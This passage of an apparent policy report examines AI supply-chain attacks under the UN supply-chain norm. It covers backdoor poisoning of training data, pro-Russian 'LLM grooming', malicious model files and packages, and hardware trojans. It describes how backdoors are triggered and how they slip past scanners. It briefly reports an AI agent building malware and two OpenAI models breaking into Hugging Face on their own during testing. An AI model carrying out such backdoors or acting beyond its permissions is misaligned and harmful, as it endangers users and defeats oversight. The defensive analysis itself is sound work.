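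$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. At that rate, someone who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Someone who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 successful comments, which automated posting software could manage. The estimate covers a single set of English-language filters. The researchers also didn't post on live websites, where moderators would have deleted some of the comments. Advertisements failed as a route, because their text appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them.

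Three years earlier, it was still unclear whether an outsider could reliably insert anything into a large training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do it. One uses datasets that are only lists of web addresses, usually of images, so each user downloads the content afresh. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular image datasets for $60 a year.

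The other way used Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots for people who want to copy the whole site. The snapshot program works through the articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can change an article minutes before it is copied. An editor may soon remove the change from the live page, but it stays in the snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning in a simulation, not on a real dataset. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of one dataset, and the resulting model mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison the data, and found none. After they warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted a checksum for each item so that users can detect replaced content.

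### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an implausible amount of text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions.

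Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first.

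Their measure was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as unpredictable as a series of draws from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in all four sizes by the end of training. With 100 documents the attack failed.

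The larger models had more training data, about 20 tokens per weight, so the same 250 documents made up a smaller and smaller share of it:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack still worked about equally well on all of them. One likely reason is that the extra clean text hardly ever contained the trigger, which is also partly why backdoors survive safety training. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When the team fine-tuned a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

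The experiment showed that 250 documents could make a model write nonsense after a strange word, but not that they could teach it to do something more harmful, such as write insecure code. It covered models with up to 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models have. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that made the model switch to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. The team also put the documents directly into the training data. Anthropic considers getting them there an attacker's main difficulty, ahead of writing enough of them.

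### What survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poison survives later training on clean data and whether it can cause a more harmful behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on web text that included 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose when it met a trigger.

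The more effective trigger was a file location containing a company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request. The largest model produced the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests, and the smallest for 13.1%. Without a trigger the models almost never produced it, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

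However, that success took about half a million poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a meaningless string as the trigger instead, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, and this result comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to more harmful behaviour, though a 1.4% success rate might be enough for an attacker with thousands of potential victims.

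Later training sometimes removes the poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in fine-tuning data, and further training on clean data stopped it from working. Graf and colleagues tested poison without a trigger, using short texts that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this 19-point gap to about three points.

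In those tests, larger models kept less of the poison after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the difference firmly. But the ordinary questions and answers in fine-tuning data could remove a general opinion while leaving a backdoor in place, as safety training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

### The Pravda network

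The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through public text is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. It involves opinions and false stories, with no known trigger. *Link by link* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London, counted roughly 90 sites and more than 6 million articles, with a new one every few seconds. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, and called this "LLM grooming".

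Some evidence supports that view. DFRLab noted that the English site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, although many ordinary sites do the same. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His boast shows that the idea was circulating, but not that the Russian government directs the network.

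The dispute over the network's effect began with a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, according to the AI Incident Database. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and gave no real response in another 18%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

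*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation.

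Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that no mainstream outlet had covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot finds little reliable material and uses whatever there is. This explains the citations persuasively but doesn't rule out grooming. A network that publishes every few seconds will be the only source on many obscure subjects, and its owners may well want that. The study was also small and used only English questions.

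Later measurements show that the result depends on the subject and the language. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, and two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-affiliated centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

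Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported that the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from a different source, a fake human rights organisation. The chatbots treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them in 16.6% of answers, and rejected them in some way in 52%. These studies counted different things, so their figures can't show whether the problem is growing.

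Most of these tests also provide little evidence about training data, because many chatbots search the web while they answer. A page from a search can spoil an answer without changing the model's weights, and the operator can block the site. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attributed the differences they found mainly to how assistants search. ISD found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers, but concluded that outsiders lack the data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

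DFRLab looked for evidence in the training data itself. By November 2025 Common Crawl had saved about 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the large open model it used, a version of Llama 3.1, was trained only on data up to December 2023. When given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the article almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a page in the archive may never reach a model.

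DFRLab also cited the 250-document experiment as a reason for alarm, but the comparison is weak. The experiment's trigger appeared almost nowhere else, while the web contains an enormous amount of other writing about Ukraine that influences a model in different ways. The danger is greater in small languages and on obscure subjects, where there is less other writing to outweigh the propaganda.

Developers can filter the network's domains out of their training data, as the Latvian company Tilde did for a multilingual model (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). The list of blocked domains needs constant updating because the network keeps adding new ones. The network's material also spreads through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages.

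### A planted trigger and repeated propaganda

Training data fall under the norm as a component of the model, even if each web page does not. A web page is not obviously an ICT product, since nobody installs it and the passage on norm (i) in the 2025 United Nations report refers to suppliers and vendors of "ICT equipment and systems". But the model trained on the page is a product, and Sherman also treats training data as part of its supply chain. The norm's first sentence protects the integrity of that chain as well as the finished product. States also listed training data among the things to secure, though only when discussing threats.

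If a state plants documents that make an agent run the state's commands, all five conditions of the test hold. The model is a product, and the planted function is deliberate, hidden from both the user and the developer, and able to breach confidentiality, integrity and availability. Even the gibberish trigger could meet the harm condition if someone put it in letters to a tax office whose chatbot then stopped working. Other governments could therefore object as they could to a backdoor the state had ordered from a developer. The operation would be systemic in Levite's sense, and unusually wide, since it could affect every developer who uses the same archive, including those in the state's own country.

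The norm's second sentence gives another ground for complaint. It says states should also seek to prevent the proliferation of "malicious ICT tools and techniques", which need not be part of a finished product. Text written to plant a backdoor could count as such a technique before any model is trained on it, although the UN texts don't discuss this possibility.

Here the developer is a victim, and its home state can meet the norm by encouraging sensible precautions. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of a page and comparing successive copies of the same page. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can catch everything and recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

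Propaganda that a model merely repeats doesn't meet the harm condition, because a false answer about Ukraine may mislead the user but doesn't normally compromise a system. The propaganda does change the model's weights, but so does every other page in the training set, and the Pravda network published on its own sites without breaking into anyone else's. If changing the weights in this way counted as damaging the model's integrity, a government could call any foreign newspaper it disliked an attack on the supply chain, which would conflict with the respect for human rights in norm (e).

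In their 2025 report, states dealt separately with covert information campaigns that states use to influence another country (paragraph 22) and harmful hidden functions (paragraph 23), and they didn't mention such campaigns under norm (i). A government that objects to the Pravda network would do better to rely on paragraph 22, or on the rule against intervention in another state's internal affairs if it can show that a state is responsible. Content rules that a state imposes on its own developers are a separate matter.

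Some poisoned data falls under the norm even without a trigger. For example, a state could publish hundreds of fake programming guides that recommend an insecure setting, which coding models then learn to recommend. The guides contain only false advice, but people who follow it open their systems to intruders. How the text enters the training data also matters. A state that buys lapsed domains to replace the contents of someone else's dataset has tampered with that dataset, even if the new contents are only propaganda.

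Poisoned web pages may leave better evidence than a backdoor that a developer trains into a model. Public archives keep dated copies, so investigators who know the trigger can search for pages that contain it and find out who registered the sites. Anonymous comments would be much harder to trace. Even strong evidence of poisoned pages wouldn't fully clear the developer, who could have published them before training as an alibi.

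## What does the norm ask when a model hub or AI software package is compromised?

An attacker can harm people who download a model without interfering with its training. They can hide a program in the model file, upload an imitation under a trusted name, or take over a software library that AI applications install automatically. Most of the known culprits are criminals or security researchers, so the question under the supply chain norm is usually what governments should do about tampering they didn't carry out.

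### How a model file can run a program

Weights are only numbers, but some file formats store instructions alongside them. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, from the security company TrendAI, points out that Python's pickle format and older PyTorch files can execute code when someone loads them.

A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding something that a program had in its memory. The program that loads the file follows the steps in order, such as making a list, putting numbers in it and calling a function. A harmless file might call a function that arranges numbers in a table, but whoever wrote the file can instead choose one that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs as the file loads, before anyone uses the model, and has the permissions of the person who opened the file. On a tax office's server, it could copy passwords or open a connection for an intruder.

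Hugging Face developed the safetensors format in 2022 to avoid this problem. The first eight bytes of the file give the length of a header, which lists each block of weights with its dimensions and position. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory without calling any function named in the file. The format also forbids bytes that the header doesn't list, so nobody can append a second file. A safetensors model can still have a backdoor in its weights.

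The format also doesn't protect users who run other files from the same download. Some models come with Python code, which runs if users turn on an option called "trust_remote_code". ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake version of Meta's Llama, uploaded on 24 November, whose settings pointed to a program for stealing passwords. With the option on, the program ran before any weights were loaded. An AI agent had built the fake and tested it on its own machine, where the program published the agent's access key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of real victims.

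GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, has a different weakness. Each file contains a chat template, which arranges the user's message and any instructions before the model processes them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how an account called Mir2k hid a program for controlling Windows computers in GGUF files, after the last block of weights. The account later changed the template to make the model print a command that unpacked the program. The program was harmless until someone ran the command, but a user might trust the model's instructions, and a coding agent might run them without asking.

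Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. That is about one in 650,000, although a scan can detect only the kinds of attack it was designed to detect. Mir2k's change to the template shows that checking files only when they are uploaded isn't enough, because account holders can replace them later. A cautious user keeps to one specific version and checks each new version before updating.

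### Impostors and abandoned names

Malicious uploads were a known problem well before 2026. In February 2024 JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One opened a connection to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggested that researchers might have been responsible. JFrog later counted 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, according to TrendAI. A year after the first report, the security company ReversingLabs found two models that had escaped the hub's scanner. Their pickle files were deliberately broken at a point after the malicious code, so the scanner failed on them, but a computer loading them would run the code before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within a day.

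An attacker can also rely on a familiar name. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October on numerous fakes of Alibaba's Qwen2 model that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no model.

In 2025, researchers at the American security company Palo Alto Networks showed that an attacker could even use a model's real name. Programs usually find a model by its account and model names. If the owner deleted the account, somebody else could register the same name, upload a different model under the old address and wait for existing programs to download it. The researchers did this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed, and gained access to the environments where those services ran the models. Google responded by scanning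 for abandoned models every day.

Libraries have a similar weakness. In December 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python libraries. PyTorch's test version required a package of the same name from PyTorch's own site, but the installer installed the public one instead. For five days, people who installed the test version on Linux also received code that copied files from their computers, including private keys. The uploader said it was security research, but that is hard to reconcile with taking private keys.

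### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. It often has access to the keys for all of the user's accounts with those companies, so it's an attractive target. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. The maintainers believe that attackers who had compromised Trivy stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These versions collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

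LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure is more plausible. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions, but 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute for the malicious versions alone. Over the longer period, the rate is about 780 a minute, or 46% of normal installations, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations fetch the newest version.

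Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that more than 2,500 organisations may have had credentials exposed, but notes that estimates vary considerably. Investigators linked the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group. Martin's (2026) *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports an Australian police estimate that the group's whole campaign, which also hit other developer tools, compromised more than 1,000 organisations. The two figures probably count different things, because an organisation's credentials can be exposed without anyone using them.

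The second attack, in October, exploited a mistake that the maintainers had noticed months earlier. In the project's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) says that on 27 May somebody published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team removed the file and decided to cancel the exposed keys, but never cancelled that one. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool and found an access token (a kind of password for programs) with full control over the project's code repositories. The attacker used this access to steal two engineers' tokens.

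Normally, an account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve each release. The team had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release system and point it to a malicious repository. They then started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. The malicious version went online at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and PyPI froze it at 13:23.

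The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon accounts to see which AI models the accounts could access. That suggests an ordinary criminal motive, since criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and no organisation has confirmed a breach.

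The second attack was harder for users to detect. In March, the project's public source code was clean, so users could have found the code added to the package by comparing the two. In October, the project's own release system built and published the malware, much as SolarWinds delivered a backdoor in its own update. A check that the package came through the official route would probably have passed.

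### What the states involved should do

The malicious LiteLLM releases meet the first four conditions of the test for a harmful hidden function, because they were products to which somebody deliberately added concealed code that breached confidentiality. There is no public evidence that a state ordered either attack, so other governments could complain under the norm only if a state had failed to meet its own responsibilities.

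The state where the attackers live can investigate them. In August, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia with crimes connected to TeamPCP. Neither has been tried yet. According to 91.7 The Wave's *Mandurah man charged over role in alleged sophisticated cybercrime syndicate*, the Australian police and the FBI began parallel investigations in April, after several companies that track cyber threats gave them information. The case is a good example of a reasonable step under the norm, and it also fits norm (d), under which states should consider how best to cooperate in prosecuting criminal uses of ICT. If Australia had ignored the companies' information, the United States and other affected countries could fairly have accused it of neglect.

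The state that hosts the hub or package index is better placed to limit the damage. The United States hosts all the main services in these cases. Hugging Face is based in New York, an American nonprofit runs PyPI, and Microsoft owns GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers keep their code. According to the security company SOCRadar, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added a related flaw to its public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting two days after the March attack. Federal agencies must fix the flaws on that list, and organisations in other countries can use it too.

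In paragraph 34(h) of the 2025 United Nations report, states assigned much of the remaining work to companies. They recognised the private sector's "crucial role" in protecting the supply chain and preventing harmful hidden functions, and encouraged sharing information with it. They also agreed that they should "continue to encourage the private sector to play an appropriate role", but didn't explain what that role is. Such encouragement is weaker than the 2021 guidance, under which states can consider requiring vendors to build in security.

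This division of labour makes sense for removing malicious files, because a hub can remove them in minutes without knowing who uploaded them. It works less well when the private body has little money. People create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and the index relies on outside researchers and users to report malware. It received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. The grant programme Alpha-Omega supports the posts of the two security engineers who wrote PyPI's account. A government that depends on such an index could cheaply pay for another engineer, so it does very little if it offers only encouragement.

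States attack through these services too. In February 2024, Japan's computer emergency response team reported that Lazarus, a hacking group that the United States links to the North Korean government, had uploaded malicious packages to PyPI. Two had names similar to a popular encryption library's. They weren't AI packages, but the same method would work for those. If the attribution is right, North Korea's conduct meets the fifth condition as well, and on the broad reading of the norm other governments could object to it directly. The United States would still be only the host, no more to blame than if a criminal had uploaded the packages.

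### Can national measures protect a worldwide hub?

Because hubs are concentrated in the United States, a good American rule about stolen accounts or abandoned names would also protect users in countries that have no such rule. When Hugging Face disables a repository, nobody in any country can download it from there, but copies may survive elsewhere. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that after Hugging Face disabled the models Düzgün had found, one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models. Hubs therefore need to exchange warnings, even between countries whose governments distrust each other.

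Concentration also means one break-in could affect users everywhere. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing them.

Other governments may also worry about what the host state could demand of a hub. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. A host state could also secretly order a hub to send a doctored file to a single ministry abroad. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a foreign government would have trouble ruling it out unless it could compare checksums with users elsewhere.

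Under paragraph 34(h), companies are to play their role in line with the laws of "the countries within which they operate". States didn't specify whether a hub operates only where it has staff and servers or wherever people download its files. Under the first reading, a few governments set the rules for everyone. Under the second, any government could order the hub to remove a model, perhaps for political reasons. States also mentioned "promoting openness" in the same paragraph, which is a reason to keep removal orders narrow.

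For now the hubs make most of these decisions themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others without safeguards remained. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Because the labels disclose this change, it isn't a hidden function. A model sold for breaking into computers could still be a malicious ICT tool, whose spread states should also seek to prevent, but the UN texts don't define that term either. Nvidia, which makes the chips that many of these models run on, has announced that it is buying Hugging Face, so a company with its own commercial interests in AI would take over these decisions.

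A country can protect its own users without controlling the hub. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and Chinese users can download models from domestic hubs such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A less drastic option is a national mirror, a local copy of approved models and packages that ministries install software from. The operator could wait three days before adding a new release, a delay that PyPI gives as an example for individual developers. That delay would have kept out all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, because PyPI blocked each one within three hours.

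The delay can hold back urgent security fixes, so the operator would need a way to let those through early. The delay also works only if someone else discovers the problem during the three days. The torchtriton package stayed online for five days, long enough to enter such a mirror. If every user waited, fewer people would notice problems, and the index would depend more on researchers who scan new releases. A small country could run a mirror for its own ministries fairly cheaply, but it would still rely on a few foreign companies and nonprofits for most of what it copied.

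## Can AI chips carry hidden functions, and are tracking features among them?

A ministry that has checked its model file and its libraries still has to trust the chip that runs them. A tampered chip could change some of the weights as it loads them. The model would then give different answers, even though the file on the ministry's disk matched the one the developer published. Researchers have built such a device. The main dispute between governments over AI chips, however, is about features for locating chips or switching them off, which some American lawmakers have openly proposed.

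### Where someone could alter a chip

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, concealed change to a circuit. It usually stays inactive until a signal, such as a particular sequence of data, activates it. It then does something outside the chip's specification, such as leaking a key or corrupting a result.

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways to insert a hidden function before a chip is made. Often, one dishonest participant is enough. An engineer at the design company can add the function. A supplier can hide it in one of the ready-made blocks of circuitry that designers buy to save time. Someone can intercept the design files as they pass between companies. The factory can also change the design before it makes the chips.

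Tampering is still possible after the chip leaves the factory. A packaging plant joins the chip to its memory and could add or swap a component. Another company then builds it into a server with a management controller, which is a small separate computer that lets staff restart or update the server remotely. In June 2025 the US agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in one widely used kind of controller. That flaw was accidental, so norm (j) covers it, but it could give an intruder much the same access as a deliberate implant.

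Firmware is easier to alter than circuitry because the chip itself stays the same. Accelerators normally accept only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature, so an attacker needs the signing key, a flaw in the signature check or the manufacturer's help. Signing keys are sometimes stolen, as in 2022, when a criminal group broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its signing certificates. The certificates were for Windows programs, not AI chip firmware, and other criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. Anyone who handles a finished server in transit can also open it and add a device, as the NSA did with routers.

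### A trojan that swaps a model's weights

Warnecke and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from the American company Xilinx. They ran the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture, so they didn't have to make their own chip. The trojan targeted a model that recognises traffic signs for a self-driving car.

An accelerator's makers usually don't know which models customers will run on it, so the attack has two stages. The attacker first adds the trojan, a dormant circuit, during design or manufacture. Once the chip is in use, the attacker gets a copy of the model, works out a few changes to the weights that would create a backdoor, and loads them into the trojan, for instance through an update. The accelerator can't hold the whole model at once, so it fetches the weights from memory in batches. The trojan monitors the memory addresses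 to detect batches that contain the target weights, and replaces those weights with the attacker's values just before the calculation.

With 30 weights replaced, the system misclassified 78% of stop signs as right-of-way signs when the image contained the trigger, a pattern covering about 6% of the image. It still classified about 94% of ordinary images correctly, the same as a clean model on that hardware. The trojan enlarged the circuit by only 0.24% and didn't slow it down. Neither a checksum nor a backdoor scanner would have detected the change, because both examine the model file outside the chip.

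The dormant circuit would probably count as a harmful hidden function even before anyone loaded a backdoor into it. But to use it, an attacker needs access first to the design or the factory and later to the chip in use. Warnecke and colleagues think governments and multinational companies could get both kinds of access.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether the attack would work on the chips in data centres. The researchers loaded the replacement weights by reprogramming the FPGA, which isn't possible with a fixed chip. They argue that the trojan would carry over to fixed chips such as Google's accelerators, but they didn't build such a chip. It is also unclear whether so few changes could plant a useful backdoor in a language model with billions of weights.

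### Why inspection is hard

The obvious way to find a trojan is to compare the chip with a trusted original. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, tested this on four chips. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, and another photographed the real chips with an electron microscope and looked for differences from the altered files. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, and today's AI accelerators have much smaller features.

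A foreign buyer is in a worse position than the Bochum team because it doesn't have the design files. Even with them, it could find only changes made after the design was finished. If the designer or a supplier put the trojan into the design, the files and the chip would match. The buyer would then have to work out what the circuits do from the chip itself, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors.

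Photographing a chip's layers also destroys it, so a buyer can examine only a sample. Suppose a ministry buys 10,000 accelerators, of which an intelligence service has altered ten, and the ministry takes 100 at random for inspection. Each altered chip has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is about

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

Destroying 100 chips at around $30,000 each would have cost the ministry $3 million, for a 10% chance of finding anything. Sampling works better if every chip contains the trojan, provided the laboratory can recognise it.

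These difficulties make accusations hard to settle. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* alleged that Chinese operatives had put tiny spy chips on server boards from the American company Super Micro, whose customers included Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. The magazine stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Neither that story nor the H20 dispute has led to a confirmed case of a tampered AI accelerator.

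### The H20 dispute

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, in late 2023 to stay within those limits. 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, put the H20's performance at 15–30% of the H100's, but the H20 accounted for 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

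Meanwhile, smugglers were taking more powerful chips to China, often through shell companies in South-East Asia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that American regulators should require a way to track exported chips and should prevent chips without a proper export licence from starting up. He said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, included tracking but not the block on unlicensed chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)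 reported that the bill would require manufacturers to include location technology in their chips before exporting them.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents under Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information.

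The regulator based its suspicion on American statements and did not describe any test of a chip. Its notice, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites the lawmakers' call for tracking and says that, according to American experts, Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that went further, saying the experts had revealed that the chips already had these features. The difference matters because a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product. Foster's comments gave China some reason to ask, but they are not evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

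Nvidia replied at once that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a longer post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against adding such controls, which it called a gift to hackers. It gave the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that the NSA designed so that the government could obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure its customers. Its denial may well be true, but an outsider would have great difficulty checking it, for the same reasons that a trojan is hard to find.

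Beijing had meanwhile started to discourage purchases. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies, warning most strongly against using the H20 for government or national security work. In November they reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

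In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could export the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, to China. A month later China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy it, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The report described the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against support for its own manufacturers. The approvals suggest that security was not Beijing's only motive, although a government could reasonably accept a risk in commercial data centres that it would not accept in a ministry.

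### Trackers in shipments and Nvidia's own software

The day after the Bloomberg report, Reuters reported that American authorities had been hiding location trackers in shipments of AI servers. Crouse (2025) reports in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that the authorities put trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside Dell and Super Micro servers, which contained Nvidia and AMD chips. According to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*, the authorities chose shipments at high risk of diversion to China, to gather evidence against the people responsible. American investigators have used such trackers for decades on other export-controlled goods. The chips themselves were unaltered, so the reports don't support China's accusation about the H20.

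Nvidia has since developed a visible alternative, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. Customers can install this software to monitor their chips, and it can also indicate where the chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses operating data from the servers and the delay in their communications.

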